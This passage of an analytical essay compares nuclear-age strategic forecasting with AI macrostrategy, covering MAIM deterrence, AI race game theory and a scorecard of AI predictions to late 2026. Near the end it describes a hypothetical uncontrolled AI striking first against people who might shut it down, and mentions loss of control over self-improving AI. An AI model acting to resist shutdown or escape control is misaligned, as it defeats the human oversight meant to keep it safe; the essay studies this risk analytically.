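The game theorists did well mainly in the drug company case, where nobody represented the customers and the board faced no opponent. *Assessing Game Theory* (Armstrong 2002) points out that in the other five cases they were right 28 percent of the time, no better than chance, while role-players were right 61 percent. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green 2004), a follow-up with eight conflicts, reports that game theorists were right 31 percent of the time, students 32 percent and role-players 62 percent. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, adds that people who worked systematically from similar past conflicts got 45 percent right.

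It is less clear that Green tested game theory. Only 21 of the 558 game theorists he first approached took part, and they spent about 40 minutes on each dispute. Students who had taken game theory courses rated how far the participants' explanations applied the theory, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. Green answers that he wanted to know what game theorists do when asked for a forecast, and that they knew he expected them to use their expertise. The economist Herbert Gintis defended the theory by conceding to Green that predicting individual conflicts is "not what game theory is good at".

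Another critic, Gary Bolton, argued that a researcher needs some game theory to design a role-play, according to the blog post *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016). If he is right, theory may help researchers set up the problem even when it predicts the answer badly. Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that none of the critics' concerns threatened his conclusion.

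His results are convincing for disputes like these, though the hundreds of forecasts cover only eight conflicts. The results are a weaker guide to nuclear crises, because none of the original six conflicts was between states, and a student can imagine being an underpaid nurse much more easily than being a member of the Politburo.

### Keeping score

To find out how well experts judge probabilities, Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reports that they barely did better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes an equal chance, though they beat Berkeley undergraduates. Neither experience nor forecasting within their own specialty made a difference.

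Accuracy did depend on how forecasters thought. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many smaller ones and doubt them all. The foxes did better on both of his main measures, calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they call 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time, and they discriminate well if they give high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't. Foxes also learned more from surprises, changing their minds by about 59 percent of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19 percent for hedgehogs.

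Tetlock classified his forecasters with a questionnaire, whereas anyone who classifies famous strategists today already knows who was wrong. That knowledge could bias us toward calling Russell a hedgehog for thinking that only a world government could prevent a catastrophe. Tetlock's finding about specialists also has exceptions, since nuclear specialists did better than generalists in the 25-year forecasts of which countries would get the bomb.

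Most of the forecasts Tetlock scored in the book looked no more than five years ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* searched for forecasts over ten years or more and found little to learn from. Many were too vague to score. For example, a 1964 study predicted that by 2000 "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases will be available", which could mean a universal vaccine or just wider use of ordinary ones. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so someone who was right half the time might have been well calibrated or very overconfident. Even for the most prominent studies, the review found no sign that anyone involved had later checked the results.

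Most old forecasts also lack a baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or an extension of the trend. Without one, nobody can tell whether the strategists did worse than other long-range forecasters or had a harder subject. The spread of the bomb is one of the few exceptions. The obvious baseline was that it would continue at its existing pace, and this proved more accurate than Kennedy's warning.

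### Rapoport and Philip Green

Two critics raised more basic objections to the strategists' reasoning. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist who worked on game theory himself, argued in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) that strategists had to put numbers on how likely and how bad each outcome was before they could calculate a best choice, and that they had no sound way to get those numbers. The political scientist Philip Green argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that deterrence theory looked like science but rested on political assumptions the theorists did not defend.

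The critics were bothered by estimates like those in a table in Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War*. Kahn estimated that the American economy would need ten years to recover from a war that killed 20 million people, and 50 years from one that killed 80 million. Nobody had experience from which to derive such figures, and they still can't be tested. The later record also supports the critics on crisis bargaining, where strategists usually inferred each side's resolve from who had backed down.

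The critics' case is weaker for calculations about weapons. The American estimate of Soviet missile accuracy was badly wrong, but because it was a number, Podvig could check it against Soviet records. Groves's vaguer belief in Soviet backwardness was no more accurate. Some Soviet missile designers shared the American concern with forces that could survive an attack, so that concern was not just a product of American politics.

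### What is each method good for?

Armchair theory was most useful for finding possibilities. Schelling could show that two frightened governments might each accept more false alarms, and Iklé could ask who might set off a bomb without orders, before there was any record of either. Neither needed to know how likely these events were in order to recommend an inexpensive precaution. Games can also reveal possibilities, especially awkward ones, such as American officials being unwilling to fight for Berlin.

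Estimating probabilities takes many comparable cases and someone to check the forecasts against what happened. Forecasters of the spread of nuclear weapons could compare dozens of countries. Forecasters of nuclear war have no such set of cases, so even a careful estimate of 1 percent is partly a guess. It is still more useful than Snow's certainty because other people can compare it with their own estimates.

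Role-play has the best record at showing how an opponent is likely to reply, both in Kesten Green's experiments and in the SIGMA games. But the players have to know roughly what the opponent knows. Americans playing the Soviet General Staff in 1970 would probably not have guessed that the real General Staff saw thin covers on American silos as a sign that the United States planned to strike first.

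One remedy is to interview people from the other side, though their answers also need interpreting. Mai Elliott, who wrote a history of RAND's work in Vietnam, told the Hoover Institution audience that RAND researchers interviewed about 145 prisoners and defectors and concluded that the insurgents were highly motivated and would be very hard to beat. Leon Gouré took RAND's research in a new direction, arguing that air power could break the insurgents' morale and that villagers would blame them for the bombing. Several of his colleagues were appalled, but Gouré regularly briefed McNamara, who badly wanted to believe that the war was going well.

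## Which arguments about advanced AI have the same form, and do they carry over?

Many writers on AI macrostrategy use the nuclear theorists' concepts as well as their method. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Some study the 1940s, when scientists tried to control a technology they were still inventing. Others apply ideas such as deterrence to rivalry between states, look for models of international inspection, or use the safety rules for nuclear power plants as a guide to regulating AI companies.

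Writers often draw warnings about AI from nuclear history. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build powerful AI, because rivals would stay close behind even if security were as tight as at Los Alamos. Several writers compare advanced computer chips with uranium, since governments can try to track both. But chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and someone who steals a trained AI model doesn't need the chips that trained it.

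Critics often reject the comparison because nuclear technology and AI are so different. Hatz replies that an analogy can still provide a vocabulary, show what not to do, and make radical proposals easier to discuss, as the early plans for international control of atomic energy have done. Even learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful.

This is a good defence of using nuclear history to find ideas, but a weaker one of using it to make predictions. A government can borrow the idea of inspections and then check whether they would work for AI. But predicting that AI rivals will deter each other because nuclear rivals did is only justified if the causes of deterrence are similar too. Borrowed words can also mislead. Pelopidas thinks the word "proliferation" misled the people who forecast the spread of the bomb.

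In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important use of splitting the atom is a weapon. AI also has no equivalent of enriched uranium or plutonium, which a few suppliers can withhold. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved them to China on a large scale, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own. Even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

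Horowitz and Kahn's argument works best against plans to stop AI from spreading. Most countries that took steps toward a bomb gave up, largely because they didn't want one enough, but almost every country has commercial reasons to want AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that a country can run nuclear power plants without making bomb material, while no similar line separates civilian from military AI. Horowitz and Kahn are less persuasive about rivalry between the leading states. They concede that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven.

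### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take that possibility seriously in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They proposed a deterrence regime called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could use covert interference, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes.

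*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM both as a forecast of what states will do and as advice on how to make the result more stable. The forecast depends on four claims, and each resembles a claim from the nuclear age.

| Claim about AI | Similar nuclear claim | Verdict on the nuclear claim |
|---|---|---|
| States will find a rival's bid for dominance intolerable | A great power could not live with a nuclear-armed rival | Miss |
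| They can detect the bid in time | American intelligence could track Soviet nuclear progress | Mixed |
| They can stop it by sabotage | A Soviet first strike could disarm the United States | Miss |
| They can do so without a wider war | Governments could keep a nuclear war limited | Untestable |

MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including an unmistakable trigger, a known attacker, and enough surviving weapons to retaliate. They think MAIM lacks four of the seven and may lack the other three.

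Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that this is the wrong test. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before it succeeds. A saboteur therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the fear of sabotage can deter a developer who doesn't know who would carry it out.

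The answer is fair, but it means that the long nuclear peace is little evidence that MAIM would work. MAIM relies on the threat of what nuclear strategists call a preventive attack. Telling a rival to stop a project already under way is also compellence, which failed in most of the cases political scientists have counted.

### Would states act, and could they act in time?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, and that its rivals could not trust its promise not to use them. The state might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger even its allies. They think the most likely path to either outcome is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and design their successors.

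Russell and von Neumann reasoned in much the same way about the Soviet bomb. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to prevent it, and Soviet leaders decided against attacking China's small arsenal in 1969. Governments have been more willing to strike countries without nuclear weapons, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, but that action is weak evidence about what China and the United States would do to each other.

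Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that states would see enough danger to act, because the leading countries' AI may stay close in ability, a country that falls behind may steal the leader's models, and nuclear forces may still deter whoever is ahead. Governments also regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data center as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in ability. They say most of the leading AI companies are planning for one, and argue that states cannot base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. They also expect norms to change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

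Norms can change, but nuclear powers have had decades to get used to the idea of preventively attacking each other's arsenals and have never done so. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast.

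A rival would have to notice this first. American intelligence eventually learned to count Soviet missile silos from space, but it misjudged how accurate the missiles were and how many more the Soviets wanted. AI may be similar. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat for a state to put them underground easily. But even clear satellite images of a data center don't show how capable the AI inside is. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* criticizes the common assumption that great powers will recognize the critical threshold before a rival crosses it. Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

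In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, explains why the threshold is so hard to see. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a model much more capable after training it. They also automate their research a little at a time, so a rival may never find a clear moment to object. If the red line is a fully automated research operation, a rival that detects it may have very little time left. MIRI also finds the plan circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make states accept inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to make the threat.

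A more precise red line might not help. Participants in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warned that the more exactly someone defines a threshold, such as a score on a particular test, the less it corresponds to the danger.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that inspections could later support earlier red lines. They also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But rivals may have had other reasons not to attack the grid, so this example has the same weakness as the claim that deterrence prevented nuclear war.

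### Could sabotage stop a project without starting a war?

The Soviet first strike that American strategists feared in the 1970s would not have disarmed the United States. MIRI similarly expects that sabotage would only delay an AI project. In exercises that Abecassis has seen, players representing the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides kept going at a slower pace. This is only modest evidence, because the results of such exercises depend heavily on how much damage the organizers think sabotage would do.

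Sabotage also gets harder over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect better algorithms and chips to keep reducing the need for giant data centers, which are the easiest targets. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI for a while but probably not stop it permanently.

Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, make the more basic objection that a threat of sabotage alone gives a determined government little reason to stop. If the government gives in, it loses its AI program. If it carries on, it might succeed, and if its rivals sabotage the program, it loses about what it would have lost by giving in. Adding some further punishment to the threat could give it more reason to stop, but would also make war more likely.

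Hendrycks and Khoja respond that AI projects are now very vulnerable, and that protecting them would take so much time and effort that the developer would fall behind. They also think MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The threat could push the state toward less dangerous methods, and starting to fortify its data centers would reveal its intentions to everyone.

This answer depends on states leaving their most valuable projects open to attack, and the nuclear record on that is discouraging. The superpowers agreed in 1972 to leave their cities undefended, but both kept looking for ways to escape mutual vulnerability.

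Rehman's two co-authors, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, recommend nearly the opposite of MAIM. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes reducing the danger of conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Their approach resembles the protective measures RAND recommended for American bombers in 1956. But resilience would not stop a state from losing control of its own AI.

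The remaining claim is that sabotage would not lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China would have to consider the American nuclear policy of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI companies will become good at resisting covert sabotage and cyberattacks, which would leave missiles as the only credible threat.

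Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. To reduce them, they recommend that states agree on an escalation ladder, an idea familiar from Herman Kahn, and start with mild steps. If talks fail, the rival would learn from the early sabotage that it had crossed a line.

Schelling hoped that states could communicate through limited force in the same way, but gradual bombing did not persuade Hanoi to give up the war in the South. Two of the replies are also in tension. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who is responsible, but the victim can't learn from an anonymous attack whose line it crossed or what would make the attacks stop.

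Delaney later put numbers on a version of the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gave about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be almost powerless if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happened, he gave a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent, so the conclusion is probably false even though each premise seems more likely than not.

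The result is sensitive to the guesses, since 80 percent for each premise would give 51 percent. The calculation also leaves out the best outcome for MAIM, in which China's threat alone makes Washington hold back.

### Is it rational to race?

Others argue that the United States should try to win the race to build advanced AI, by which they usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The case for racing has four premises: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it would let a state dominate the others, it matters a great deal which state has that control, and rivals are racing or soon will be.

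Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show why racing then looks rational. Each number is a rating of how good an outcome is for one state, and the order of the numbers matters much more than their exact values.

| The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, according to its advocates | 4 | 2 |
| Race, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 1 |

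With the advocates' numbers, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, but if both race, each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if neither did.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a race between the two states because it would leave less time for safety research and raise the risk of war, misuse and loss of control. They also assign a lower value to racing alone, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. A lead of one step may not be decisive, even if a lead of fifteen steps would be. Rivals could also steal the leading model or sabotage the project. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leading state might lose control of it.

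On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised numbers, racing still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The case against racing therefore depends on whether one state's restraint makes the other less likely to race. They believe it does. Suppose that racing makes it 90 percent likely that the rival will race too. On their numbers, holding back is then better only if it brings that chance below 60 percent. They also note that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. If both states racing is the worst outcome, holding back is better even against a rival who races.

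The nuclear record partly supports the critics of racing. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years and did not come to dominate the Soviet Union, though it had few bombs for much of that time. During the missile gap scare, Americans feared they were losing a race to the Soviet Union, which had deployed about four intercontinental missiles. Rendall and colleagues see a similar danger now, since in their view China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But one side's restraint does not always lead the other to hold back, since Moscow began its atomic bomb project while Washington was still trying to keep its own project secret.

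*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formal model of why an AI race might be less stable than a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear version, a state should strike first only if the prize is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − p)D) / p

where p is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it fails, and I is the cost of the attack. If D is 100 and I is 10, the prize has to be worth 120 when p is 50 percent, but 1,000 when p is 10 percent. Forces that can survive an attack make p small, so waiting is safe. In the AI version the loser has no second strike, and waiting could mean permanent defeat.

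The model assumes that the winner would dominate the loser in every domain, which is the main point in dispute. A loser whose nuclear missiles still worked could still launch a second strike.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

AI could threaten those missiles by revealing submarines and mobile launchers through better analysis of sensor data, enabling cyberattacks that disrupt the systems that carry launch orders, or improving defenses against the few missiles that survived a first strike. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani concluded in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that nuclear deterrence would probably survive such threats.

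The technical objections are strong. Delaney points out that states can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks, and that dozens of warheads would probably survive even an ingenious attack. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could defeat such attacks and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. AI may also help the defender hide its forces.

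The arithmetic also favors the defender. If a country has 200 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13 percent. The weak point is the assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. A single discovery that exposed every launcher at once, or disabled the command system, would make the calculation useless.

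Similar warnings in the Cold War usually exaggerated how vulnerable American forces were, which is a reason to doubt the new ones. They were closer to the truth about Soviet forces, and fear of a first strike made Soviet leaders readier to fire quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think leaders might react this way if they merely believed a rival could find their missiles. AI could therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if it could not disarm anyone.

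### What is different about AI?

Nuclear theorists could assume that governments decided whether to build weapons. In the United States, private companies make many of the main decisions about AI, so a Chinese threat would work only if the US government was willing and able to restrain them. MIRI suggests that a government might let its companies continue for fear of losing the race if it interfered. Soviet arms makers also influenced policy, but unlike AI companies, they did not sell their weapons to the public.

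AI models are software, so anyone with access can copy them. The Soviet Union had the stolen American bomb design but still had to find uranium and build reactors. Someone who steals an AI model gets the finished product, though running it takes chips and skill. Easy copying makes a lasting lead less likely and controls on the spread of AI harder to enforce. It also makes sabotage less effective, since a developer can restore an earlier copy.

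A nuclear test is hard to mistake for anything else, so everyone could agree that the American monopoly ended in 1949. No single event is likely to mark the arrival of superintelligence, so rivals may disagree about whether someone has crossed a red line, and forecasters about whether a prediction came true.

AI is also changing faster than nuclear weapons did. The first intercontinental missile came twelve years after Hiroshima, and strategists then argued over much the same missiles and submarines for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can set up something easier to verify. Hatz notes that the part of nuclear history most relevant to AI may change before scholars have time to study it.

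The largest difference is that an AI system might itself become one of the parties. Deterrence works on an opponent who notices threats and wants to avoid the threatened harm, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that an AI outside human control might not respond this way. Rendall and colleagues describe a situation close to Schelling's story of the householder and the burglar. People might want to shut down an AI before it grew too strong, and the AI might act first because it expected them to try, even if both would rather cooperate. Schelling could assume that neither man wanted to be shot, but nobody yet knows what an uncontrolled AI would count as a loss, so nobody can say which threats or assurances would influence it.

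## How have strategic predictions about AI fared so far?

Nobody can yet test whether AI rivals would deter each other. But writers on AI macrostrategy have also made narrower predictions, and enough of them are now testable to allow a comparison with the nuclear record. The ten claims below come from four well-known texts.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether people could keep control of machines much smarter than themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that he expected the American government to take charge of building superintelligence. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research and surpass all humans by the end of 2027. *AI as Normal Technology*,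 published the same month by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, was more skeptical. It argued that AI would change the economy over decades, because people and organizations are slow to adopt new technology.

Claims marked "open" are not yet due.

| Claim | Source | By December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At their current rate of improvement, programs might beat the world champion at Go in about a decade | Bostrom, 2014 | A program beat one of the best players in 2016 | Mixed |
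| GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, will fall "in the next generation or two" | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | The best score rose from 60% to 94% | Hit |
| AI will score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 74.5%, and 81% by the end of 2025 | Miss |
| AI will make the leading company's software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | *AI 2027* | Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI | Hit, on uncertain evidence |
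| AI's effects on the economy will take decades | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | No large effect on GDP or employment | Open |
| The US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | No project, but growing control over releases | Open |
| China will start to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026 | *AI 2027* | No public sign of it | Miss |
| The United States will tighten export controls | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Not by May 2026, but by November | Mixed |
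| Key breakthroughs will leak to China within 12 to 24 months | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Nobody outside can tell | Untestable |
| The leading company will push ahead with automating AI research, without a pause, through 2026 | *AI 2027* | Anthropic delayed one training run by about six weeks | Mixed |

### Trends in what AI can do

Bostrom predicted when Go programs would reach the top level by assuming they would keep gaining about one rank a year. He was right that they would get there, but they did so most of a decade sooner than he expected. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years after Bostrom's book came out, because its developers had combined the older search methods with neural networks.

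*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, called progress on the benchmark surprisingly slow in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Respondents to a forecasting survey also expected too much progress, predicting a score of 88 percent by the end of 2025, but they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

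Since then, most wrong forecasts have been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of results. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It solved 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to first solve an important open problem in mathematics in about 2054. By October 2026 it had solved hundreds of them. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, was among the few who predicted this, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

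Todd found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, while the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. The reverse happened with predictions of the first Soviet bomb, when General Groves, who ran the American project, was the furthest off. Todd's finding does not show that insiders are generally reliable, because it covers one unusually fast period, and company heads who always promise rapid progress will look accurate whenever it happens.

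Two forecasts extended the trend in AI revenue and missed in opposite directions. Aschenbrenner thought a company could reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026, which *How did Leopold do* (2026) calls his clearest miss. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning revenue at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. By Todd's figures, Anthropic's annual revenue rate was about $65 billion.

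Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd says his errors came partly from often choosing a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one, when the faster one continued. He also misread benchmark scores. These usually follow a curve on which going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20 percent, so a model with a very low score can be closer to a high score than it looks.

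AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. This is only weak evidence for their view so far, because most forecasters expected the same, including Todd, who thought AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But people started using AI at work somewhat faster than forecasters expected. It helped with 5.7 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4 percent.

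### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most important claim for the arguments about an intelligence recursion is that AI will speed up its own development. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on models, staff and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

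Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument goes like this:

1. Models improve because of better methods and because of more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
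2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers have to get through the square of that, or four to nine times as much work.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure today is probably higher, perhaps about ten.

The 1.9-fold speedup in *AI 2027* applies only to better methods, which the scenario treats as half of all progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's estimate to mean that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If methods are half of progress, as in the scenario, they must be improving 2.4 times as fast, which is more than the 1.9 predicted.

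The estimate could still be badly off. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. At the low end, the prediction would be wrong. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The better model achieved only 15 percent of the human method's gain. But AI can greatly speed up researchers' coding and experiments without having their best ideas, and the prediction for 2026 required only that kind of help.

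The team behind the scenario has changed its assessment several times. In February 2026 it found that progress on its measures was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the figure at 70 to 90 percent in August. In November the team judged the speed-up from AI to be five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large had less than a 4 percent chance under even the most aggressive version of the team's model. All of the team's members now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

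Publishing the model's failure deserves credit. But American analysts also sharply cut their inflated estimates of Soviet missiles after 1961, and their estimates were then too low for years. One surprising report is a good reason to change a forecast, though it doesn't show that the new forecast will hold up.

### Governments

Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach counts several related predictions as failures, including a voluntary merger of the leading AI companies, trillions of dollars from Congress and a coalition of democracies. That seems premature given Aschenbrenner's date for the project. Bostrom, who gave no date, also thought governments would probably try to nationalize any AI project on their territory that they believed was close to a sudden leap in ability.

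So far the American government has intervened differently. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that June had called only for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Aschenbrenner and Bostrom were right that governments would come to treat advanced AI as a security matter, but none of the four texts predicted that Washington would use export controls against an American company.

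*AI 2027* was much more specific about China. In the scenario, the country's leader commits fully to AI in mid-2026 and starts to nationalize research. A single group of companies soon uses almost half of China's AI computing power, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to one site beside a nuclear power plant. There is no public sign of anything like this, and a change on that scale would be hard to hide.

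Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that most AI technology would stay freely exportable, and that the draft exempts what companies have already made public. The controls would fall far short of nationalization. The exemption also bears on another of Aschenbrenner's predictions, that openly available models would fade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades that prediction as clearly wrong and argues that the error weakens his case about rivalry with China, which depended on the United States keeping a lead that others could not close by downloading models.

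In May 2026, Dubach listed tighter American export controls among the predictions that had failed, but that verdict was out of date within months. By late November, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) was reporting tighter restrictions meant to stop China from using data centers in other countries. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had stopped sales to China and then shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The digest also reported that chips without export approval had turned up in Chinese data centers, so the tighter rules may not have kept the chips out.

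Nobody can score Aschenbrenner's warning that the key breakthroughs would leak to China by mid-2026, because a successful spy would leave no public trace and a company that discovered a theft might not announce it. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a very advanced model in the near future, and perhaps the model itself, but that assesses security and doesn't show that a theft has happened. In *AI 2027*, China steals a model early in 2027, so it is too early to judge that prediction.

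### Would a leading company slow down?

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps using its best models to build better ones, and doesn't seriously consider slowing down until late 2027. Real companies have been a little more willing to slow down. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic would not use it to improve the capabilities of future ones.

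The effect is probably small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He expects the 14-day wait to achieve more if Anthropic keeps to it, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

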